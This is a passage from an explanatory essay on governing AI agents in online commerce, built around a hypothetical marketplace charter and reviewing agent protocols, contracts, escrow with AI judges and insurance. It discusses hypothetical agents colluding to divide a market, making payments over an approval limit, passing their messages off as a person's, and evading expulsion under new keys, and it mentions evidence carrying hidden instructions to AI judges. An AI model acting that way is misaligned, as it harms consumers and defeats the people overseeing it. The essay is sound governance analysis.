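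The researchers analyzed specifications and ran no agents, so the results can't show whether agents would behave better under a protocol with all six features. They also made some historical mistakes. They treat ACP as a separate protocol, although according to Ghumare it merged into A2A in August 2025. They date A2A's extension mechanism to May 2026, but A2A Project's *Extensions* described it by July 2025. The earlier date makes it more striking that they found no governance extension for A2A, because developers had had nearly a year to write one.

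The six features suit a committee better than a marketplace. The operator has already written the charter, so the dealers' agents don't need to vote on it. The operator needs a protocol that provides a way to remove members, a reliable log, human approval for large payments, and penalties. Penalties are not among the six features because Kang and Diponegoro treat the enforcement of norms as part of deliberation and voting. Voting is poorly suited to penalizing collusion, since two dealers who had divided a market between them would be unlikely to vote to fine themselves.

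### Extension or new layer

Kang and Diponegoro think an A2A extension could in theory supply any of the six features. MCP is a worse fit, because every agent would have to act as both client and server, and because a group needs a lasting record of its members and decisions. ERC-8004 could add a registry for deliberation, but writing each message to a blockchain would be too slow and expensive for a live discussion.

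They conclude that governance is a missing layer above the protocols, not a missing feature within them. For A2A, their analysis supports a weaker claim. If extensions can express all six features, the features are missing only because nobody has written the extensions. A separate layer would still let agents using different protocols share one membership list and one audit format. This would help the marketplace if its dealers used A2A and its customers' agents used another protocol.

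### A charter as a required extension

Anyone can define an A2A extension that imposes duties on the agents that support it. For example, an agent that supports the extension for the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) must perform at least one of that protocol's roles and name the role in its card.

The marketplace's operator could publish an extension for its charter. The dealer behind the API agent would then add an entry like this to the agent's card:

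```json
{
  "uri": "urn:example:kitchen-market:charter:1",
  "description": "Both parties follow the marketplace charter",
  "required": true,
  "params": {
    "charter": "kitchen-market.example/charter-1.txt",
    "sha256": "4be1...c07a"
  }
}
```

The "uri" is the extension's unique name. The "params" field holds the charter's address and its hash, shortened here. According to Google Cloud's *Package lf.a2a.v1*, "required" means that the other agent must understand the extension.

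A2A discourages the "required" setting for extensions that only add information to a card. The charter extension should therefore also change the messages, for instance by making every request include the hash of the charter that the sender accepts. A request for a quote would then go as follows:

1. The household's agent reads the API agent's card and finds the required extension.
2. Its software downloads the charter and checks the text against the hash.
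3. It sends the request, with the extension's name in a header called A2A-Extensions and the charter's hash in the message.
4. The API agent's software looks for the name and the hash. If either is missing, it rejects the request before the model sees it.
5. If both are there, the API agent prepares the quote. Its reply repeats the extension's name to confirm that the extension is active, a step that Aion's *What are extensions* describes.

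The household's agent can be equally strict and ignore any dealer whose card lacks the entry. However, small differences in format could shut out willing partners. The specification for A2UI, an extension for sending screen elements, uses the header's older name, X-A2A-Extensions. Software that checked only for the newer name would reject an agent that had declared the charter under the older one.

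Amendments would take effect quickly. If the operator lowered the payment limit to $300, it would publish version 2 under a new name, and dealers who required version 2 would turn away agents that declared only version 1. The changeover could be awkward, though, because a dealer who marked both versions as required would be asking every customer's agent to accept two different limits.

A completed exchange shows only that the household's software declared this version of the charter. The software could have copied the hash without ever giving the model the text, and an agent that received the text might not follow it. The rival dealer has a strong reason to make the same declaration, because its agent would otherwise lose customers, but no reason to do more. The requirement might therefore spread quickly without changing how the dealers' agents behave.

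The declaration still has some use. A dealer could not easily claim not to have known about the $500 limit, and the operator could cite the declaration when suspending an account. A contract could also give it legal force. An extension could require stronger evidence, such as an attestation report with each reply, but a dealer who found that too much trouble might stop using the extension.

### Signed identity and new names

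The operator can hold a dealer to a declaration only by knowing who made it. A2A allows developers to sign their agent cards. A developer keeps a private key secret and publishes a matching public key. Software uses the private key to compute a signature for the card's text, and anyone can check that signature with the public key. Nobody can produce a valid signature without the private key, and any change to the text invalidates the signature.

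Visa applies cryptographic checks to agents' requests to merchants. Visa's *Getting started with Trusted Agent Protocol* says merchants can use the protocol to distinguish "Visa-approved AI agents" from malicious bots.

However, a signature shows only that the same key is in use. If the operator expels the rival dealer for dividing the market, the dealer can generate a new key in under a second, register another domain name and publish a new agent card. The same model can then return with the same prompt, and all its signatures will be valid.

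Protocols designed to make it easy for new agents to join also make it easier for expelled agents to return. Help Net Security's *Descope Envoy brings AI agent authentication to consumer apps* (2026) describes software for the Personal Agent Protocol, an open standard from Meta and the customer-service company Sierra. The software identifies an agent from a document about it, without requiring prior registration. It ties each session to the agent's key, so a thief could not use a copied session token. But an expelled agent could still start a new session with a new key.

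Expulsion has an effect only if returning under a new identity is difficult or puts the agent at a disadvantage. An approval scheme could make returning difficult by checking which firm is behind each application and refusing any firm it had expelled, but this would also give the approver a great deal of power over who can trade. With a reputation registry like the one in ERC-8004, an agent that changes its name loses its good scores. This deters agents only if the marketplace treats those without scores worse, for instance by limiting them to small orders, which also disadvantages honest newcomers.

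Exclusion by name works best against well-known developers, which are the easiest to find anyway. Meta, for example, could hardly bring Muse back under another name without confusing its customers. Exclusion works worst against a small dealer with downloaded weights. Reid and colleagues list agent identity standards among the gaps in the infrastructure that their proposed controls rely on.

### The Personal Agent Protocol

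Meta and Sierra announced the Personal Agent Protocol, or Poppy, on 6 October 2026, about two weeks after Amazon blocked Muse. Sierra's page about its co-founder, *Bret Taylor*, which lists the company's announcements, dates the first draft, version 0.1, to 9 October and its replacement, version 1.0, to 13 November.

The protocol's website, Personal Agent Protocol's *An open protocol for every company and every personal agent*, describes the current situation as "all or nothing". Either the company blocks an agent, or the agent signs in as the customer and can do anything the customer can. Poppy adds levels in between, which the site illustrates with a hotel:

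| Level | What an agent may do |
|---|---|
| Blocked | Nothing |
| Any agent | Search for rooms |
| After the user signs in | See reservations |
| With the user's approval | Book a room |
| Full access | Act as the user |

The hotel publishes a file called poppy.json at a fixed place on its website, with instructions for how agents connect and sign in. The guest signs in on the hotel's own page and chooses whether the agent may view the account, make changes, or both, and the agent receives matching permissions. If it has permission only to view reservations, the hotel's server can refuse a request to cancel one.

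The company's own server applies these limits, so they don't rely on the agent's honesty as the charter extension does. Version 1.0 allows finer distinctions. The specification's example, which PyTorchKR's *Personal Agent Protocol 1.0 공개* (2026) reproduces, has separate permissions for seeing orders, changing orders and using saved addresses, and marks changes to orders as irreversible.

Poppy would help with one of the marketplace's rules. Poppy requires both sides of a conversation to state whether a person or an AI is speaking, so disclosure becomes part of the message format. A dishonest dealer could still label its agent's messages as a person's, but it would have to lie in a specific field instead of staying silent.

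Signed approvals and payments tied to an approval, which would help with the payment rule, are still on the roadmap. For now, companies apply their own checks. The financial company Mercury lets customers' agents request transfers but says it sends money only after the request passes the account's approval policy.

Poppy does not cover the ban on dividing markets. The protocol governs what an agent may do at one company, so two dealers could divide their customers while every agent stayed within its permissions. Poppy also contains no common charter. It gives companies a shared way to state their rules, but each company chooses what to allow.

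The launch partners included Shopify, Stripe, Walmart and Instinct. JPMorgan Chase blocked both Instinct's agent and Muse from customer accounts in October. According to PYMNTS's *Meta and Sierra’s Poppy Lets Customers Set Limits for AI Agents*, OpenAI and Visa were among 35 companies that joined soon after the launch. Taylor, Sierra's co-founder, sits on OpenAI's board. By November, Poppy had more than 100 partners. Amazon, Google, Anthropic and Perplexity were not among the launch partners. Amazon's absence matters most for Muse, because Poppy would address one of Amazon's complaints by having the agent identify itself.

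The partners' decisions could spread the protocol very quickly. PyTorchKR reports that Muse now looks for a Poppy file on every site it visits, and that Shopify automatically publishes one for every store. Shopify merchants can therefore take part without doing anything, and no marketplace charter has had comparable distribution.

But being a partner can mean very little. Sierra presented the lender Synchrony as a live user in its announcement, but according to PyTorchKR, the text described Synchrony only as exploring what it might do. When PyTorchKR checked the files of three Shopify stores and Mercury on 17 November, all four still used version 0.4. That version is incompatible with version 1.0, so an agent that supported only version 1.0 could not use any of the four.

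### Conformance tests and rival protocols

A conformance test checks whether software follows a specification, often by sending it sample messages and examining the replies. Poppy already has a validation tool for companies. A test of the charter extension could confirm that an agent's card contains the right hash, that its signature is valid, and that the agent rejects requests from partners who haven't declared the charter. These checks are easy to automate and repeat daily.

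The rival dealer's agent could pass all of these tests while dividing the market. A tester could also pose as a competitor and offer to leave the agent the restaurants in exchange for the households. A refusal would be weak evidence, because the dealer can change the model or the prompt afterwards, and agents can divide a market without exchanging messages.

Developers can also choose between protocols. The Stack reports that Visa, OpenAI, Google, PayPal and Mastercard published frameworks for agент payments in late 2025, and that analysts worried about fragmentation. PayPal's *Making Sense of the AI Shopping Protocol Moment* (2026) describes OpenAI's protocol as designed for merchants who want to connect to ChatGPT, while Google's Universal Commerce Protocol aims to work across many platforms. The Agentic AI Foundation's *How does agentic commerce work* adds that no single protocol covers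 a full purchase across the web. A charter attached to one protocol might therefore apply when an agent asks for a quote but not when it pays.

This choice limits how much any protocol can require. If the charter extension cost the dealers money, they could take orders through a protocol without it. Poppy's open-source licence would also let them copy the protocol and drop the rule. An agent that can operate a browser, as Comet and Muse do, needs no protocol to buy an oven from a website.

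A dealer that leaves a popular protocol also loses the customers whose agents use it. If most households' agents required the charter extension, even a reluctant dealer would probably add it to the card. The protocol's maintainers could insist on a rule that costs dealers little, such as labelling an agent's messages. It would be harder for them to insist on a ban on dividing markets, because a dealer might earn more by breaking the ban than from the customers it would lose by leaving.

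Connections between protocols could also weaken a requirement. Visa told investors that it was making its system interoperable with Google's, which should spare merchants from supporting each separately. But when software translates a request from one protocol into another, a charter declaration carries over only if the second protocol has a field for it and the translator fills it in.

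## Contracts and pledges by the parties behind the agents

When an agent's software accepts a charter, the promise belongs to the person or firm behind the agent, because the agent owns nothing and nobody can sue it. Contract law has allowed this for some time. The American Arbitration Association's *Introducing the Legal Context Protocol* cites the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which is in force in nearly every US state. Under the Act, two programs can form a contract between their users even if no human reviewed the terms.

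The operator of the kitchen-equipment marketplace can therefore make the dealers and developers responsible for keeping to the charter, even without access to their software.

### Signing the charter or passing it down

The operator could have every participant sign the same text. The dealers would sign in order to sell, and the consumer agent's developer would sign to have its agent admitted. Reid and colleagues call a shared environment with agreed rules "federated governance", but they leave out cases in which a human principal breaks those rules, and a contract is mainly for handling such cases.

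A shared text can also give the participants rights against one another. In the 1890s, yacht owners entered a race by writing to the club and promising to follow its rules. One yacht broke a rule and sank another. In *Clarke v Dunraven*, the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, held that the owners had made a contract with each other by entering, although each had dealt only with the club. The owner at fault had to pay the damages the rules provided for. In the same way, a dealer who lost money because a rival broke the charter could claim against the rival without waiting for the operator to act.

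Many participants do not build their own agents, so they need promises from their suppliers. The dealer behind the API agent could sign the charter and put the same terms in its contract with the model's developer, using what lawyers call a flow-down or pass-down clause. But a shop that sells espresso machines usually lacks the bargaining power to change a large developer's standard terms. The rival dealer, who downloaded the weights, may have no supplier to ask. Without such a clause, either dealer would still be liable to the operator for its agent's breaches but could not recover the money from anyone else.

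A signed charter can give the operator the right to inspect a dealer's payment software, suspend the dealer during an investigation, and take disputes to a named court or arbitrator. Anyone the charter grants rights to can claim damages for a loss. But if the charter sets a fixed sum for each breach, US courts generally enforce it only if it is a reasonable estimate of the loss, and they may strike it out if it is meant to punish. An operator who copied the fines in the Cournot experiment, which went as high as a firm's whole profit for the round, might be unable to collect them.

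The charter can also forbid more than the law does. US antitrust law prohibits dealers from agreeing to divide their customers, but it may not cover dealers whose agents gradually divide them without any agreement. A contract could ban that too, though the operator would have to distinguish it from ordinary specialisation.

A contract binds only those who accept it. If the household accepts the marketplace's terms but the developer of its agent refuses to sign, the operator's clearest claim is against the household, just as Amazon's was against its own customer.

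### The Legal Context Protocol

Signed paper contracts suit a marketplace with two dealers, but not one where agents meet new sellers every minute. The Legal Context Protocol (LCP) is a standard for recording which terms governed a deal between agents. The American Arbitration Association (AAA) and the blockchain company Integra Ledger released it on 24 June 2026. The AAA is a century-old nonprofit that administers arbitration, in which a private decision-maker settles a dispute with a result courts can enforce. Google, IBM and Wayfair were among 17 other founding contributors, according to the AAA's *AAA® and Industry Leaders Launch Legal Protocol for Agentic Commerce* (2026).

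The Legal Context Protocol requires very little. *The Standard*, part of a pre-launch draft, tells sellers to put a file called legal-context.json at a fixed place on their websites. The file needs only one field, the web address of the seller's terms, and the terms must be a separate document that software can download. The blockchain research firm Four Pillars examined the files released at launch and describes the same structure.

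Sellers can add further information, which the protocol arranges in four levels:

| Level | What the seller provides | What the parties can prove later |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The address of the terms | Little, unless the buyer kept a copy |
| 2 | A hash of the terms | Which text applied |
| 3 | A requirement that the buyer sign | That the buyer's key accepted that text |
| 4 | A dispute forum, a returns process and contacts | Where and how to bring a claim |

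At level 1 of the Legal Context Protocol, going ahead with a purchase counts as consent. The protocol claims the same legal basis as browsewrap, in which a website links to its terms but never asks visitors to accept them. That basis is shaky. In *Nguyen v. Barnes & Noble* (2014), the Ninth Circuit refused to hold a shopper to terms linked at the bottom of the page, because nothing had prompted him to read them. An agent's owner would find it harder to plead ignorance if the agent had downloaded the terms before buying, and a level 3 signature is even better evidence of consent.

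A seller's terms could change between an agent's first visit and its payment. Four Pillars explains that, from level 2, the Legal Context Protocol (LCP) therefore recommends that the seller include a hash of the terms in its offer. The agent downloads the terms, computes their hash, and stops if it doesn't match the one in the offer. Otherwise it saves a copy of the terms and pays, and the receipt repeats the hash. According to LCP's *Level 2*, if the seller later changes the terms, the old text still governs that sale.

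LCP has no charter because each seller chooses its own terms. The marketplace's operator could have every dealer include the same charter in its terms, and the record of each sale would then show which version applied. This resembles the charter extension for A2A, but LCP also specifies the governing law and the body that will hear a dispute.

The American Arbitration Association acknowledges in *Who Governs Contracts Between AI Agents?* that LCP "does not make an agreement enforceable". It also doesn't block any deal or solve the problems of model mistakes or doubts about an agent's authority. If an agent breaks the payment rule, the payment still goes through.

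### A $700 purchase without approval

The Legal Context Protocol's *Appendix A* follows a company's purchasing agent as it commits to spend $25,000 a year with a supplier. The buyer's policy requires human approval above $10,000, so a person reviews the terms before the agent signs. The example ends there, without anything going wrong.

In the marketplace, suppose that the household's consumer agent is looking for an espresso machine. Its developer has signed the charter, which allows households to claim against developers for their agents' breaches and sends disputes to the AAA. The purchase might go as follows:

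1. The consumer agent's software downloads the API agent's terms, which include the charter, and checks the hash.
2. The API agent offers a machine for $700. The consumer agent's software ought to ask the householder, but a faulty update has removed that step.
3. The software signs an acceptance with the household's key and pays. The API agent's software checks the signature and sends a receipt.
4. The next morning the householder sees the charge and uses the returns address in the dealer's file. The dealer takes the machine back and refunds $700 minus $90 for freight and repacking.
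5. The householder asks the developer for the $90. The developer refuses, saying that somebody in the house must have approved the purchase.
6. The householder files a claim with the AAA and submits the charter, the signed acceptance and the receipt.
7. The arbitrator orders the developer to pay. If it still refuses, the householder can ask a court to confirm the award and then collect the money like any other court judgment.

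The record proves that the charter had a $500 limit that night, even if the operator has since raised it to $1,000. It also proves that the household's key accepted the terms and that the price was $700. But it doesn't show whether a person approved the payment, which is what the two sides disagree about. The signature in LCP's example covers the hash, the details of the deal and the time, so it would look the same with or without approval. Any record of the approval is on the developer's servers.

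The charter could treat a payment as unapproved unless the developer produces a record of the approval. A dishonest developer could still forge that record, so it would be safer for the householder to approve large payments on their phone, with a separate key that the agent's software can't use.

However, few people would go to arbitration over $90. The Legal Context Protocol's *Level 4* acknowledges that settling disputes after a failure is uneconomic for large numbers of small deals. One alternative it lists is trusted software that checks, before or around the time of payment, whether the seller delivered what it promised.

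### Adoption, and consent by software in court

Public evidence shows more support for LCP than use of it. At the launch, the software company UiPath said it looked forward to exploring the protocol in regulated industries. The Legal Context Protocol's *ACP Integration* describes a possible integration with the Agentic Commerce Protocol, the checkout standard from OpenAI and Stripe, and invites that protocol's working group to write the official guidance.

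Four Pillars notes that nothing forces sellers to adopt LCP, which would take work now and benefit them only in the occasional dispute. OpenAI, Stripe and Coinbase, which are behind some of the largest payment and checkout protocols for agents, are not founding contributors to LCP and could build the same functions into their own protocols. Four Pillars thinks a real dispute in which LCP's record carried legal force could settle whether sellers adopt LCP.

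Courts have already considered contracts made by simpler software. In 2017, a fault at the cryptocurrency exchange Quoine let a trading program owned by the firm B2C2 sell ether at about 250 times its market price. Quoine cancelled the trades. In 2020, Singapore's Court of Appeal held that the cancellation broke Quoine's contract with B2C2. The judges accepted that the programs had made binding contracts without human involvement. To decide whether B2C2 had taken advantage of a mistake, they asked what its programmer knew when he wrote the software.

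That test worked because the program always gave the same output for the same input, so the programmer's intentions explained its behaviour. But nobody writes down in advance what a language model will agree to. A court might instead ask what the deployer knew about the agent's past mistakes, but this would be a new test.

### Escrow and AI judges

On 10 July 2026, a consortium of 27 companies launched the Internet Court, an open standard meant to settle disputes between AI agents without a human court or arbitrator. The GenLayer Foundation leads the consortium, which includes the cryptocurrency exchange OKX. Two agents make a deal and put the money in escrow, where a blockchain program holds it until the deal is complete. If they disagree, several AI systems running different language models decide the dispute, according to The Sociable, which discloses a commercial connection to the subject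 of its article.

If the $700 had stayed in escrow until delivery, the householder could have objected the next morning and perhaps recovered the money before the dealer shipped anything. Escrow also lets the winner of a dispute collect without having to find the loser or persuade a court. Civil disputes in the United States take 344 days on average, according to The Sociable.

But a verdict can move only the money in escrow. If two dealers divide the market for a year, households overpay by far more than the price of one espresso machine, and the escrow for the disputed sale holds none of that extra money. The operator could ask dealers for a deposit, but one large enough to cover such losses would keep small shops out.

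The AI judges also have to rely on the evidence the parties submit. Cryptography can prove that a dealer signed a delivery note, but not that the delivered machine worked. *ADRP* (Stone, 2026), a proposed procedure for disputes between agents, therefore separates whether a proof is valid from whether the contract was satisfied. A party might also hide instructions to the judges in its evidence, which is a form of prompt injection. Using several models as judges should make this harder, unless the same trick works on all of them.

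The consortium described the standard as ready for any agent to adopt. Internet Court (2026) had published instructions for agents in March, when its contracts ran on a test network. Test networks use tokens with no monetary value, so those contracts don't show how the system would handle a dispute over real losses.

LCP leaves the decision to whichever forum the parties choose, such as an AAA arbitrator, and courts have long enforced arbitrators' awards. It is less clear whether a court would enforce a verdict from a group of language models against money held outside the escrow.

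### Clauses for the suppliers of agents

Many companies will first face these questions when they buy an agent. In *Contracting To Address Agentic AI Governance* (2026), the law firm Mayer Brown advises them to define what it calls an authorised action profile, which lists the agent's purpose, the systems and data it may use, the actions it may take alone, those that need human approval, and those it must never take.

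The marketplace's payment rule would fit easily into such a profile. Payments above $500 would go on the list of actions that need approval, and the supplier could add a transaction cap to enforce that requirement. The ban on dividing markets is harder to write as a prohibited action. Mayer Brown recommends defining prohibited actions specifically, but an agent may break this ban just by not bidding.

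The firm also suggests that customers require:

- a notice at any point of interaction that the user is dealing with an AI agent;
- logs detailed enough to reconstruct what the agent did and whether it had permission;
- periodic reviews and audits;
- clear liability when the agent exceeds its limits.

These clauses protect the customer that signs the contract. They might not help a household that bought an oven from the customer's agent. But Mayer Brown adds that a company can require its supplier to follow company policies. If a dealer adopted the charter as its own policy, that clause would require the supplier to follow it too.

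Small dealers may be unable to get such terms, but large buyers can. An opinion article in Observer urges the biggest banks, health systems and retailers to agree on minimum requirements for agent suppliers, as far as antitrust law allows. These would include independent test results, access to evidence after an incident, and a right to suspend the agent until the supplier fixes a problem. Smaller companies would benefit if suppliers then built one product to meet those terms. Joint requirements could work well for a general rule such as disclosure, but large banks have no reason to negotiate for a kitchen marketplace's $500 limit.

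### AIUC-1 and insurance

A buyer can't easily check that a supplier is keeping its promises, so the contract may require a certificate from an outside auditor. AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents, was developed with input from companies including JPMorgan Chase and Microsoft. Independent auditors verify that agents meet it, and insurers have begun to write policies based on it, according to Observer.

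The marketplace's operator could check a certificate more quickly than each dealer's software. A certificate could also cover a developer that would never let a small marketplace inspect its systems. But AIUC-1 is a general standard, so an agent could pass the audit without following any of the marketplace's own rules. The dealer could also change the prompt or remove the payment check after the audit, as it could after any inspection.

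Insurance could make certification more than a formality. Observer gives the example of cyber insurers, which made multi-factor authentication (a second check at login, such as a code sent to a phone) a condition of cover, so companies that wanted to stay insured adopted it. An insurer that has to pay for an agent's unauthorised purchases has a similar reason to ask whether the payment check works.

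Insurance can also weaken the incentive to be careful, because the insurer pays for part of the damage. A dealer whose premium stays the same after three breaches has little reason to prevent a fourth. Raising the premium after each breach would help, but only if the insurer learns of the breach, and as Observer notes, companies have reasons to underreport their own incidents.

### The White House Accord

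The companies that develop the most widely used models made a different kind of joint promise on 29 September 2026, in a one-page document titled "White House Accord on Super Intelligence: Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". Executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed it, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended the meeting with Trump but did not sign.

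The accord asks each company for four layers of oversight:

1. Controls that monitor its models' capabilities and alignment, including cyber, biological and chemical risks.
2. An internal team that checks whether those controls work and makes sure that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator.
4. An independent committee of the board that receives the reports of both.

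Most of this concerns how a company supervises itself. One line deals with what agents do: the controls should ensure that models do not hack technical systems or access them in unintended ways. This applies to an agent that breaks into a marketplace's database, but not to one that makes a $700 payment without approval, hides that it is an agent or leaves restaurants to a rival. Those agents may be using only systems they are allowed to use.

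The accord, which President Trump called "morally binding", isn't legally enforceable, so a household or marketplace that suffered a loss could not claim damages under it. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, the accord also does not appoint a common auditor or specify a testing method. Two companies could therefore both say they had complied after very different audits.

The accord's advantage over a marketplace's contract is that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it. They supply the models behind almost all the agents that Staufer and colleagues documented, and no kitchen marketplace could get them to sign its own charter. The accord has hardly any rules for agents so far, but the signatories agreed to meet regularly to develop standards, which governments might later put into law. If those standards covered disclosure or human approval, they would reach far more agents than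 any private contract.

### Whether liability changes the agents

Signing a contract or pledge does not by itself change what any agent does. Any remedy also comes after the harm, perhaps months later. A refund can make up for an unwanted espresso machine, but not for a leaked customer list.

Proving a breach can be just as difficult, because the evidence is often in the records of the party that committed it. Observer cites Nick Leeson, the trader whose hidden losses of about £827 million destroyed Barings Bank in 1995. He also ran the office that recorded and settled his trades. A dealer that keeps the only log of its agent's approvals has the same opportunity to hide mistakes.

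The IETF's *Acta Signed Receipts* (2026), a draft proposal for an internet standard, warns that a dishonest operator can alter or omit log entries without anyone noticing. It proposes a signed receipt for each decision about a tool call, which records the tool, the decision and the time but not the prompt or other sensitive details. The dealer could send each receipt to the marketplace immediately without revealing its business, and could not change it afterwards without the marketplace noticing. The marketplace would still have to check for missing receipts, for instance by matching receipts against payments.

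The best reply to these objections is that liability gives people a reason to use the technical routes. If the developer has to pay whenever its agent spends more than $500 without approval, installing a policy engine can save it money. The developer is also better placed than the operator to install one, because it controls the software. It can choose the cheapest control, so the charter doesn't have to specify the technology.

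The size of the incentive depends on who can claim. A large developer would not worry about paying one household $90, but a faulty update affects every customer who receives it. If 10,000 households each lost $90, the total would be $900,000, enough to pay for a good deal of testing before the next update. Most of those households would never file a claim, so the charter would have to let the operator claim for all of them together. As with the fines in the Cournot experiment, liability deters a breach only if the expected cost of liability is at least as large as the gain from the breach.

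This works less well for breaches that nobody notices. A household can see an unexpected $700 charge on its bank statement, but not that an oven would have cost $60 less if two dealers had competed. The developer or dealer therefore has a much stronger reason to prevent unauthorised payments than to prevent market division, even if the second does more damage.

Liability also means little to a firm without money. The rival dealer might close and leave the claims unpaid. The operator could admit only dealers that have a deposit or insurance. Insurance would shift some of the risk to an insurer that can pay, and the insurer would have good reason to insist on a payment check that the dealer can't switch off.
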